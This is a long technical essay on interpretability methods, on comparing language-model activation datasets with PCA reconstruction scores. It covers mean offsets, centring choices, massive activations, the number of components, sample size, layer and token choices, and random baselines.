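The thesis also doesn't report how often either model answered the genre questions correctly. If GPT-2 small rarely named a genre, its scores may reflect a failure at the task, and there would be no reason to expect them to depend on the question's meaning.

The comparison of model sizes is also weak evidence. If the five other endings in the table had been ordered at random, the three about genre would have ranked above the other two one time in ten. The comparison covers only two models, and Jorgensen's interpretation of XL relies on the last of its 48 layers. A single component also makes up a smaller share of XL's activation space than of GPT-2 small's.

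Later work more firmly supports the idea that models can represent a question in much the same way when its form changes. Variengien and Winsor transferred the last token's activation between prompts with the question before the story and prompts with the question after it. The models still answered the transferred question about the new story, so the activation represented the question in a way that did not depend on the prompt's layout.

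Cheng and Kriegeskorte directly tested the effect of rewording a question in Llama-3-8B. They fitted a function to predict each story's activation under a reworded emotion question from its activation under the topic question. They then used it to predict activations under the original emotion question, for stories not used in the fitting. Outside the earliest layers, the predictions were almost as good as those from a function fitted to the original wording.

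It is less clear whether this ability grows with model size. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict the probabilities a model gave to the answers to a question about a text, using only the model's activations on the text without the question. They tested the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and found that rewording the question had varied effects. One of the rewordings also changed the permitted answers from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False". Different companies trained the two models on different data, so even a consistent difference between them might not be due to size.

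### Evidence from newer models

Jorgensen's thesis states that its GPT-2 experiments cover only a handful of features, too few for strong conclusions about when a model represents a feature in the same way across texts. It recommends work on larger models and other architectures, and on methods that make causal predictions from activations. It treats the reconstruction scores as a more formal measure of similarity than the two-dimensional t-SNE plots it uses elsewhere, partly because the two agreed on the family stories. Both came from the same activations, though, so their agreement is little evidence that the pattern would appear with different stories.

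No published study appears to replicate the three experiments on a newer model. The closest studies change both the method and the model.

*DecodeShare* (2026) records activations while a model generates text for several tasks. It subtracts each task's mean, pools the activations from all the tasks and computes one set of principal components. For each task, it then takes the variance within the subspace formed by the leading components and measures what fraction lies along each component. Because all the tasks share these components, the result does not depend on a choice of reference task. However, it does not give the loss that Jorgensen plotted, which comes from projecting one task's activations onto another task's components.

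In the forum post *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024), a self-described beginner, looked for the smallest subspace that a single text needs. The method ranked directions by SVD, restricted every layer's additions to the residual stream to the top n, and searched for the smallest n at which the model still gave the text its usual probability. One short text needed 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions, which might seem to conflict with Jorgensen's result.

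The subspaces for four different texts overlapped about as much as random subspaces of the same sizes would, to within about 1%. For example, if each subspace spans 46% of the dimensions, two random ones would share about 21% of the space. tailcalled calls this a null result and notes that combining activations from all the layers may have hidden a real pattern. The result does not contradict Jorgensen's experiments, which kept the layers separate. Subspace overlap also counts every direction equally, and a subspace with almost 1,900 dimensions includes many along which the activations barely vary. Two texts could share the few directions along which their activations vary most without much effect on the total overlap.

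Cheng and Kriegeskorte's design is the closest to Jorgensen's, because they also asked different questions about the same stories and took activations from the last token. They first tested how much of the change between two questions they could reproduce by adding one fixed vector to every story's activation, then allowed rotation, stretching and more complicated transformations. The fixed vector accounted for the largest share of the change they could explain, especially in early layers. Changing the question therefore mostly shifted all the activations together and changed their relative positions less. If the same is true of GPT-2, subtracting each dataset's own mean before projection would remove much of the difference between Jorgensen's questions.

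## How much of the score comes from the average activation?

Subtracting a mean changes the score only if that mean is some distance from zero, as it is in GPT-2. Jorgensen showed this by averaging the cosine similarity between pairs of activations. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average would be about 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, and an offset that they all share raises it. Researchers call activations that favour some directions anisotropic.

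On text from an open copy of GPT-2's training data, the average for the residual stream is above 0 at every layer in all four model sizes (small, medium, large and XL). The plots' vertical axes run to about 0.7 for XL and 0.8 for the others. In large and XL, this offset starts small and grows over the first few layers. In every size, it grows in the last few layers. Attention outputs have a smaller offset at every layer, while MLP outputs have one mainly in the second-to-last layer.

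If every activation has length one, the average cosine over all pairs (counting each activation's pairing with itself) equals the squared length of the mean. An average cosine of 0.7 therefore means that the mean accounts for about 70% of the squared length. This share can be even larger in newer models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, and found average cosines between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers where the models' representations of different languages were most mixed.

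Jorgensen warns that the offset inflates reconstruction scores and shapes their trend across layers. It explains the late rise in the GPT-2 XL curves better than their early fall, because the offset in ordinary text starts small in XL, while the scores for the family stories start high. The scores more likely start high because every prompt ends with "is", so the last-token activations are nearly identical until attention separates them. For prompts like these, the mean can be much larger relative to the spread than for ordinary text.

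Jorgensen also found the words whose vectors best match each mean. At layer 30 of GPT-2 XL, the lists for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories were almost the same, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". At layer 29, after subtracting the mean for ordinary text, the fantasy list started with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering". So most of each mean was a general offset, and the remainder reflected the genre.

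### With one component, the score is nearly a cosine

Let μ be the mean of the reference activations and C their covariance matrix. Along a direction v of length one, their average squared length is:

vᵀCv + (vᵀμ)²

The first term is the variance along v, and the second is the squared length of the mean along v. Uncentred SVD finds the v that maximises their sum. If the mean is long compared with the spread of the activations, the second term dominates, and it is largest when v points along the mean.

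The first component must capture at least as much squared length as the direction of the mean does. It follows that:

sin²φ ≤ λ₁ / ‖μ‖²

Here φ is the angle between the first uncentred component and the mean, and λ₁ is the largest variance in any direction after centring. If the mean's squared length is 25 times λ₁, φ is at most about 12 degrees.

*PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) calls it a folk theorem that the mean and the first uncentred component point in nearly the same direction, and proves that the directions are identical if the first centred component is parallel to the mean. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026), Cao, Huang and colleagues found that the cosine between the mean and the first uncentred component was close to 0.99 in the inputs to the last MLP block of Qwen3-0.6B. The mean also grew relative to the activations during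 training, mostly in the early and middle layers.

When v is almost parallel to μ, projecting an activation x onto v keeps about |cos(x, μ)| of its length, so its retained share is about cos²(x, μ). A one-component score therefore measures how closely the projected activations align with the average reference activation, and differences among the reference texts hardly affect it.

This probably applies to Jorgensen's rewording experiment, which kept one component, because the warning about inflated scores makes sense only if the thesis did not centre the activations.

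Keeping more components reduces the average activation's effect on the score but doesn't remove it. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) points out that if the first uncentred component lies along the mean, centring removes it and moves every other component up one place. This holds only if little variance remains along the mean's direction after centring. Ten uncentred components then amount to the mean plus the first nine centred ones.

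### Three ways to centre

In the earlier worked example, dataset A had variances of 8, 4, 1 and 1 along four axes, and B had 6, 1, 5 and 0. Both had a mean of zero. Now suppose A has a mean of (10, 0, 0, 0) and B has a mean of (10, 0, 0, 3), so the means share a large offset along axis 1 and differ by 3 along axis 4.

Let c be whatever vector the researcher subtracts from B's activations before projecting them. With C now standing for B's covariance matrix:

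retained share = (trace(VᵀCV) + ‖Vᵀ(μ_B − c)‖²) / (trace(C) + ‖μ_B − c‖²)

A's top two components are axes 1 and 2 whether or not the data is centred, because A's mean lies along axis 1. So only the choice of c changes the score.

| Subtracted from B | Retained share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 107/121 = 0.88 | Do B's activations, offset included, lie along A's main directions from zero? |
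| A's mean | 7/21 = 0.33 | Do B's activations stay within the flat region that A's main directions form around A's mean? |
| B's own mean | 7/12 = 0.58 | Does B vary around its own mean in the same directions as A? |

Without centring, the shared offset contributes 100 of the 107 units retained. A dataset with the same mean as A and 12 units of variance, all along axes 3 and 4, would score 100/112, or 0.89, slightly higher than B's score, even though it varies in none of A's main directions. If it were centred on its own mean, it would score 0.

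Subtracting A's mean removes the shared offset but keeps the difference between the means. That difference lowers B's score because it lies along axis 4, outside the subspace. If B's mean were (10, 3, 0, 0), the difference would be just as large but inside the subspace, and the score would be 16/21, or 0.76. Subtracting A's mean is useful for detecting activations outside the region the reference dataset occupies. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues did this in their study of emergent misalignment.

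Subtracting B's own mean leaves only the directions of variation to compare, so the score cannot detect a change that moves every activation by the same amount. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that such a shift is a large part of the effect of changing a question. A researcher who centres this way can report the distance between the two means separately.

Centring can also change the reference components. If A's mean were (0, 0, 0, 10), its top two uncentred components would be axes 4 and 1. The subspace would then lose axis 2, which holds 4 of A's 14 units of variance.

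### Languages that differ mainly in their means

*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) tested whether a model's representations of different languages differ in their means or in their directions of variation. The model was XLM-R, which was trained on 100 languages to fill in hidden words. It has twelve layers, and its activations are vectors of 768 numbers.

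For each of 88 languages and each layer, about 262,000 token activations were collected from web text. The language's mean activation was subtracted, and enough principal components were kept to explain a fixed share of the variance. The median subspace had 335 dimensions. Shares from 75% to 99% gave similar results.

They then replaced activations with their projections, let the model continue, and measured its perplexity. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that the model gives to the correct word, so doubling it means halving that probability. They compared three projections for text in a given language:

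- **The language's own subspace, passing through its own mean.** Perplexity generally rose only a little, although the projection removed more than half of the dimensions.
- **Another language's subspace, passing through that language's mean.** Perplexity rose substantially.
- **Another language's subspace, moved to pass through the first language's mean.** In the middle layers, perplexity was only moderately higher than with the language's own subspace.

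The second projection subtracts the reference dataset's mean, and the third subtracts the projected dataset's own mean. Their results differ by the same vector for every token, which is the part of the difference between the two means that lies outside the subspace. Removing this vector restored much of the model's performance, so the damage from the second projection came largely from the difference between the means. The gap between the two projections tended to widen in deeper layers.

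Comparing the covariance matrices directly gave a consistent result. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference between two languages was no larger than the difference produced by rotating one language's subspace by five degrees, or by stretching or shrinking its axes by a factor of 1.6.

The means also affect what the model predicts. Chang and colleagues shifted activations from one language's mean to another's and projected them onto the second language's subspace. The share of predicted tokens in the second language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, and the share in the original language's vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%. Centring each language on its own mean would therefore remove information that the model uses to determine the language of its output.

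This is stronger evidence than a reconstruction score because it includes the effect on the model's predictions. But two subspaces that each fill almost half the space would overlap considerably by chance, so the third projection is an easier test than it would be with ten components. The study also covers only one model, and 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European, which Chang and colleagues say may exaggerate the similarity.

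### What the means leave out

Two clouds can have the same shape even if each text and its translation occupy different places within them. Chang and colleagues compared whole clouds, so their method could not detect this. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) followed individual texts. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt for 7,500 competition mathematics problems in eleven languages, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Subtracting a problem's activation in one language from its activation in another gives the change due to translation.

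MEAN-SVD builds a language subspace from only the eleven language means, so the subspace has at most ten dimensions. DIFFPCA builds one by subtracting each problem's average over the eleven languages, rescaling what remains to length one, and finding the principal components. The comparison measures the share of each translation change that each subspace retains, averaged over problems and pairs of languages.

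At the middle layer where the ten mean-based directions retained the least of the change from translation, they retained 42% to 59% on problems left out of the fitting, depending on the model, and 24% to 45% on a separate set of 250 grade-school problems. DIFFPCA did only slightly better, at 48% to 61% and 30% to 46%. The mean-based directions would retain nearly all of the change if translation into a given language moved every problem by the same vector, so a good part of the change in these layers depends on the problem as well as the language.

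This result is compatible with the one for XLM-R, because a constant shift could be the main difference between two languages' activations even if individual problems also move relative to one another. Centring each language on its own mean would remove the shift and keep these changes, but a score based on the whole set of activations would not show which problem had moved where.

Punglia and colleagues also computed components from all the activations without using language labels. On the grade-school problems, these components retained 26.5% of the change due to translation in one model and 34.6% in another, slightly more than the mean-based directions did (24.0% and 32.8%). A subspace can therefore retain much of this change without being specific to language. Neither language subspace contained everything about language, since newly trained linear classifiers still identified the language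 more than 99% of the time after the researchers removed the subspace.

### A few very large values

Some coordinates of an activation can be far larger than the rest. Whether centring helps depends on whether those coordinates are large in every token or only in a few.

Cao and colleagues studied the largest 0.1% of activation values in Qwen3-0.6B. The mean activation contributed little to these values early in training, but late in training it accounted for about 95% of the square of a typical one in deep layers. Subtracting the mean greatly reduced these extremes. The normalisation before an MLP block evens out the lengths of token vectors, which may be why single tokens did not dominate there.

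In the residual stream, the largest values often belong to the first token of a text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that its length jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers of several models. They proved a lower bound on how much this concentrates the activations:

share of the first uncentred component ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

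M is the squared length of the first token's activation, R is the total squared length of the other activations, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others line up with the first. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the first activation has length 100 while each of the others has length 1. Then M is 10,000 and R is 99, so one component holds at least 99% of the total squared length even if α is 0.

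Centring barely changes this. If the other tokens are at right angles to the first, subtracting the mean removes only 1% of the squared length along the first token's direction. In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did prevent the strong concentration by deleting what the first MLP block adds to the first token, which kept that token's length within twice that of the others.

The direction of the huge activation is also nearly the same for every text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) shows this for Qwen3-4B on inputs from different tasks, and finds that the direction changes little through later layers. Two unrelated datasets that both include tokens with this activation will therefore share a dominant direction, and the subspace from each could reconstruct the other's activations almost perfectly.

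Leaving out the first token solves the problem in some models but not others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports how much of the centred variance lies along the first principal component of middle-layer activations:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
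| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Special tokens are markers that the tokeniser adds, such as one for the start of a text. Without the start marker, Llama's figure stayed at 91% even after the researchers dropped the first token. The result therefore depends on how the software prepares the text as well as on the model. Jorgensen's story experiments used only the last token, so the length of the first token's activation vector cannot have dominated their scores.

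As with Pythia-160M earlier, a reference subspace that contains the dominant direction can score highly however badly it fits the rest. If that direction holds a share w of the projected dataset's variance, then:

retained share of the rest = (retained share − w) / (1 − w)

When w is 0.97, a retained share of 0.98 means the subspace keeps only a third of the remaining variance. In an extreme case from the same study, sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

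The property a researcher wants to compare may lie outside the few components that hold most of the variance. In many of the models that Holmström and colleagues tested, two components held 98% of the variance at the layers they examined. At such layers, linear classifiers that used only those two components identified a text's language no better than chance, while classifiers that used the remaining directions were right 96% to 99% of the time. But a large offset does not always come with this concentration. OPT-6.7B had an average cosine of 0.99 but needed 3,477 components to reach 98% of the variance.

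### Removing or rescaling long activations

A direct remedy is to drop unusually long activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in the seventh layer of Qwen3-8B, excluding the 0.8% of activations longer than five times the median reduced the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. The effect depends on the cutoff. In layer 30, cutoffs of five or ten times the median reduced the share from 75% to 8%, but a cutoff of twenty times removed no activations.

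Researchers need to filter both datasets in the same way, since components computed without the long activations may reconstruct those activations badly. They should also filter before computing the mean. In the example with 100 tokens, the first token alone moves the mean by one unit, the length of an ordinary activation. Subtracting that mean gives every other token the same artificial offset, and about half of each of those tokens' squared length then lies along the first token's direction.

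Rescaling every activation to length one keeps all the tokens but limits the influence of each. In the same example, the first token's share of the total squared length falls from 99% to 1%. Punglia and colleagues rescale for this reason before computing their components. Rescaling the reference dataset can change which directions enter the subspace, whereas averaging the retained shares of individual activations changes only how much each projected activation counts toward the score.

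Whitening goes further and rescales the directions until the data vary equally along all of them. This is too much for a reconstruction score, because if a researcher whitens the projected dataset with its own covariance matrix, any k-dimensional subspace retains exactly k/d of the variance, whichever reference dataset the subspace came from.

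## How do the number of components, the layer and the sample change the score?

After choosing a formula and a centring method, a researcher still has to choose the number of components k, a place in the network, and the texts and tokens to record. Each of these can change which of two datasets scores higher.

### The number of components

Keeping more components never lowers the retained share. Each new component is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so it adds the projected dataset's variance along one more direction, and variance can't be negative. When k reaches d, the subspace is the whole activation space and every dataset scores 1. With a small k, the score measures how much the projected dataset varies along the reference dataset's strongest directions. A large k also includes the weaker directions, but it brings every score close to 1, so the scores differ little between datasets.

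The ranking of two datasets can reverse between these extremes. Suppose a reference dataset has variances of 6, 3, 2 and 1 along four axes. Dataset E has variances of 5, 0, 1 and 4 along the same axes, and dataset F has 3, 3, 3 and 1.

| k | Retained share of E | Retained share of F | Alignment index of E | Alignment index of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1 |
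| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

E scores higher than F at k = 1 and lower at k = 3, and both rankings are correct. Half of E's variance lies along the reference dataset's strongest axis, but most of the other half lies along its weakest, which is added to the subspace last. F varies equally along the top three axes. The alignment index gives both datasets the same score at k = 1, because neither varies more in any other direction than it does along the strongest axis. Unlike the retained share, the index can fall as k grows, because its denominator grows too.

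Jorgensen ranked the reworded questions with k = 1, which corresponds to the first row of this table. The thesis does not show whether the order would be the same for larger k.

In a real model, the first few components can miss a difference between datasets. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tunes a language model on one dataset and then on another, and examines its activations on test prompts for each. The two groups of activations overlap completely in a plot of the first two principal components, yet a linear classifier can tell them apart. Those two components account for less than 13% of the variance, and the first ten for less than 30%. A reconstruction score with k = 2 would miss the direction that separates the groups.

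### A fixed number or a share of the variance?

The same k can account for very different shares of a dataset's variance. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) computes 30 components of the residual stream in six models. These components explain 40% to 90% of the variance, in spaces of about 5,000 dimensions.

Many researchers instead fix the share of variance and let k vary, which can give very different values of k. Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025), in *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, recorded from monkeys as they pushed on a handle. Reaching 90% of the variance took more than 75 components for motor cortex neurons, but only 4 for the motor units that drive the muscles.

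Components that reach a variance threshold on one dataset also may not explain as much of the variance in another dataset projected onto them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) averages a language model's activations while it plays each of several hundred characters. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explain 70% of the variance among these averages. But the components of this "persona space" explain only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in the models' replies on an ordinary chat dataset.

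Choosing k by a variance threshold works well with one reference dataset at one layer, because every projected dataset is scored with the same k. If the reference dataset or the layer changes, k can change too, which affects the score. Suppose 90% of the variance takes 5 components for prompts written to a template and 500 for ordinary text. Almost any third dataset will score higher on the components of ordinary text, because that subspace has a hundred times as many dimensions. Similarly, a score may rise from one layer to the next only because k has risen. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), a study of image-recognition networks, avoids this problem by choosing a k that covers more than 90% of the relevant variance in most cases and using that k at every stage of a network's training.

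Plotting the score for every k is even better, and it takes little extra computation because one decomposition gives all the components in order. Two more curves help with interpretation. One is the projected dataset's score on its own components, which is the maximum at each k. The other is the score of reference texts that the researcher did not use to compute the components.

If a study needs a single k, the researcher should choose it before seeing the comparison. *time2time* (2025), which examines models that forecast time series, keeps 20 components. With 20, activations for market crashes and calm periods separate clearly, but the separation blurs as k increases. The paper attributes the blurring to details of individual time steps, which may be right. But choosing k because it separates two groups well makes the separation weaker evidence that the groups differ.

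### Sample size and held-out texts

Suppose a researcher records one activation for each of 200 reference texts in GPT-2 XL. These activations span at most 200 of the 1,600 dimensions, so 200 uncentred components (or 199 after centring) reconstruct them perfectly, even if the activations are pure noise. New activations from the same source may lie partly outside those 200 dimensions. If the source varied equally in every direction, the components would retain only 200/1,600, or 12.5%, of the new activations' variance.

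A smaller k doesn't remove the problem, because the components of a small sample point in somewhat wrong directions. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives a formula from Johnstone and Lu for the size of this error. In the simplest case, the data have one strong direction and equal noise in all directions:

cos²φ = (ω² − c) / (ω² + cω)

Here φ is the angle between the sample's first component and the true strong direction, c is d divided by the number of texts, and ω is the extra variance along the strong direction divided by the noise variance along any one direction. The formula holds in the limit where d and the number of texts are both large. If ω² is less than c, the cosine is 0, and the sample's first component contains no information about the true direction.

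For 200 texts in 1,600 dimensions, c is 8. If ω is 10, then cos²φ is 0.51, and the sample's first component is about 44 degrees away from the true direction. With 10,000 texts, cos²φ would be 0.98.

The sample also overestimates the variance along its own components. With the noise variance set to 1, the variance along the true direction in this example is 11. Along the first component of the 200 texts, the variance is about 20 for those texts but only about 6 for new ones. *PCA in High Dimensions* describes both effects, and *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) suggests that the error in direction is less widely recognised than the error in variance.

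Errors in direction matter most when components close to the cutoff have similar variances. In the earlier worked example, dataset A had variances of 8, 4, 1 and 1, so its third and fourth axes have equal variance. With k = 3, the subspace includes only one of them, and which one depends on chance variation in the sample. Dataset B has variances of 6, 1, 5 and 0 along the same axes, so it scores 1 if the subspace includes the third axis and 0.58 if it includes the fourth.

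To allow for these errors, a researcher can hold out some of the reference texts, compute the components from the rest, and project the held-out texts onto them. The held-out score measures how well the components reconstruct new texts of the same kind, so it is the fair standard for the projected dataset's score. As a similar control in neuroscience, *Rule-based modulation of a sensorimotor transformation across cortical areas* randomly splits trials of one type into two equal groups, computes components from one, and projects the other onto them.

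Jorgensen's plots include a curve for the reference dataset, but the method has no step for holding out texts. If Jorgensen computed both the components and the curve from the same texts, part of the gap between that curve and the others comes from fitting the components to those particular texts.

The split should keep related texts together. If one story appears with several questions, all its versions belong on the same side. Otherwise, the held-out score partly measures how well the components reconstruct stories they were fitted to.

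The alignment index needs similar care, because its denominator is the variance captured by the projected dataset's own components. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* computes those components from one part of the data and measures how much variance they capture in another. The index can then exceed 1, because components computed from one part are not guaranteed to capture the most variance in the other.

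The two datasets should be the same size for two reasons. First, a larger reference dataset gives more accurate components, so it will tend to reconstruct new texts better even if it is no more similar to them. Second, components computed from a small projected dataset fit that dataset too closely, which inflates the denominator of the alignment index and lowers the result. The size of the projected dataset has little effect on the average retained share itself, only on how much that share varies from sample to sample. Taking random subsets of equal size from both datasets removes the imbalance, and repeating this several times shows how much the score varies.

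Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that compares how two sets of vectors arrange the same items, has a related problem. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that standard CKA gives inflated scores for random matrices when the vectors have far more dimensions than there are samples, while a corrected version does not.

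The number of texts needed depends on k and on how quickly the variances fall. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, used 10 million activations at a time to study the full range of components in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. Across five separate samples of that size, no singular value's standard deviation exceeded 0.5% of its mean.

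Far smaller samples are common. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) computed two-dimensional subspaces for five categories of request that a model might refuse, training on 60 of the 100 requests in each category. To test stability, they resampled the training data and recomputed the subspaces. The average overlap was 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. They call the subspaces highly reproducible because random ones would overlap by less than 0.001.

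However, subspaces for different categories overlapped by an average of 0.67, 0.27 and 0.33 over the last 12 layers of the same three models. If the stability figures compare each category with itself, as the description suggests, then in Llama and Mistral resampling changed a subspace about as much as switching category did, which a comparison with chance alone would not show.

### Layers and the residual stream

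The residual stream accumulates the outputs of successive layers, so a score computed on it can hide the effect of the latest layer. Suppose two datasets have the same residual stream up to layer 20, which varies only along axis 1, with a variance of 9. The MLP at layer 21 then adds independent variation with a variance of 1, along axis 2 for the reference dataset and along axis 3 for the projected dataset. With k = 1, the retained share after layer 21 is 0.9 for the residual stream but 0 for the MLP output.

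*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) calculates how similar this accumulation makes the layers. It uses CKA to compare every pair of layers and combines the results into an "effective depth", which is 1 if all layers have the same representation and equals the number of layers, L, if their representations have nothing in common. If every layer's addition were equally large and unrelated to the others, the effective depth would be 2L/(L + 1), which is 1.96 for a 48-layer model and less than 2 for any number of layers.

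In 15 of the 16 language models tested, the effective depth was even lower. Copies with random weights also had a low effective depth, so the similarity between layers comes largely from the architecture and doesn't mean that the layers do nothing.

A curve of residual-stream scores over 48 layers therefore contains far fewer than 48 independent pieces of evidence. If two curves cross at layer 35, the change may have built up over many earlier layers. Late changes may also be harder to see. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that in Llama 3.1 70B, the length of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers.

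The choice of layer can determine the result. Sharma and colleagues found little overlap between refusal categories in early layers and much more in middle and late ones. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that in Llama, the answer subspaces of different tasks overlap more around layers 16 to 20, close to an important step in the computation at layer 18. A study that reports one layer should choose it using separate texts, or show the curve for all layers as Jorgensen does. Such curves can also rise or fall because the mean activation changes between layers.

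### Attention outputs fill fewer dimensions

Wang and colleagues found that attention outputs vary in fewer directions than MLP outputs or the residual stream. They measured this with the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Each pᵢ is one singular value divided by the sum of all of them. If all d singular values are equal, the effective rank is d, and if only one is above zero, it is 1. After centring, the effective rank was typically about 60% of d for attention outputs and about 90% for the other two. These are some of their results for middle layers, with the share of d in brackets:

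| Model and text | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, mixed English text | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English text | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, GitHub code | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English text | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |

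The last two rows are exceptions, where the residual stream has the lowest effective rank.

The sites also differ in how many components the model needs to make good predictions. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations at one site in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B with zeros, which made its predictions worse, and then restored the components one by one. Undoing 99% of the damage took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

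The same k therefore usually covers more of the variation in attention outputs and tends to give them a higher retained share. This is partly due to the matrix that converts the attention heads' results into the block's output. Wang and colleagues show that this matrix shrinks some directions much more than others. Because the matrix is the same for every text, it pushes the attention outputs of any two datasets towards the same directions, even if the model processes the datasets differently.

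The size of this effect is hard to predict when k is small. Effective rank uses singular values without squaring them, so weak directions contribute more to it than to a reconstruction score. Dataset A has an effective rank of 3.6, or 91% of its four dimensions, yet two components account for 86% of its variance.

The mean activation can also outweigh the effect of effective rank. In Jorgensen's family-story plots, the lowest value marked on the vertical axis is 0.1 for attention outputs, 0.3 for MLP outputs and 0.5 for the residual stream. This is the opposite of the order expected from the effective ranks, probably because the residual stream has a larger offset from zero. Raw scores from different sites are therefore not comparable. The order of the datasets within each site is more informative, as is each score divided by the held-out reference score at the same site.

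### Which tokens to use

Recording only the last token's activation, as Jorgensen did for the stories, gives every text equal weight. It also makes the score sensitive to how the prompt ends and how long it is. GPT-2 adds a different vector to the token embedding at each position, so prompts of different lengths already differ at the last token before the first layer.

Averaging over the whole prompt makes the ending less important, but it can make the direction of the average depend on prompt length. If the first token's activation has norm 100 and the others have norm 1, as in the earlier example, the first token contributes a vector of norm 2 to the average for a 50-token prompt and norm 1 for a 100-token prompt. In a dataset with prompts of different lengths, this variation could become the first principal component.

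Gahtan and colleagues averaged over each passage and found one exception to their pattern, Gemma-3-12b, whose effective depth was about 17% above the theoretical value. Rescaling each token to length one before averaging was enough to make it consistent with the other models. Under the four corrections they tried, the model's effective depth was 27% to 42% below the theoretical value.

Using the activation at every token as a separate data point gives a much larger sample, but tokens from the same text are often highly correlated, so 200 texts of 100 tokens are not equivalent to 20,000 independent texts. Long texts also count for more than short ones. If all the prompts begin with the same words, their activations on those words are identical, because causal attention prevents later text from affecting them. These identical activations raise the score but provide no information about how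 the datasets differ.

The first token's huge activation can also make the score change abruptly. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that this activation appears at a fixed layer in each model, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M, regardless of the text. A score computed over all tokens could therefore jump at that layer for any pair of datasets.

Prompts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. For arithmetic, Jorgensen made every prompt five tokens long, including a special token. Matching token counts is harder with natural text, and impossible for some comparisons. Punglia and colleagues note that translating a problem changes its tokens and wording, and perhaps how the model represents the mathematics, so they call the resulting differences "language-associated variation".

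### Settings to report

For other researchers to reproduce a score, a study needs to state:

- the exact model and tokeniser, and the full texts or the code that generates them, including any special tokens;
- the layer, whether numbering starts at 0 or 1, and whether the activations come from the residual stream (before or after the layer), the attention output or the MLP output;
- the token position, or how the study averages or combines several positions;
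- the number of texts in each dataset, any texts they share, and how the researcher split the reference dataset;
- the mean subtracted from each dataset, and any filtering or rescaling, in the order applied;
- k, or the rule for choosing it and the k that resulted in each case;
- the formula for the score, including whether it squares lengths and whether it averages or pools activations;
- how much the score varies across repeated samples or splits.

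Publishing the components and the mean as well would let others project new datasets without rerunning the reference texts. In GPT-2 XL, ten components and the mean take up only 17,600 numbers per layer.

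## How high must a score be to differ from chance?

Suppose ten components from one dataset retain 5% of another dataset's squared length in GPT-2 XL. Ten random directions would retain only about an eighth as much, so 5% is high by that baseline. But random directions are the easiest baseline to beat as well as the easiest to compute, and 5% may not be high compared with a stricter one.

### What random directions retain

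Take an activation of length one and measure it along d perpendicular directions that together fill the activation space. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1. If the directions have a completely random orientation, no coordinate tends to be larger than any other, so each square averages 1/d. Any k of them therefore add up to k/d on average:

expected retained share = k / d

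This holds for every activation, so it also holds for every dataset, whatever its mean or shape. With ten components in GPT-2 XL, the expected share is 10/1,600, or 0.6%. The standard deviation for a single activation is about 0.3 percentage points. Measured by length instead of squared length, the same random subspace retains about 8%, the square root of 0.6%.

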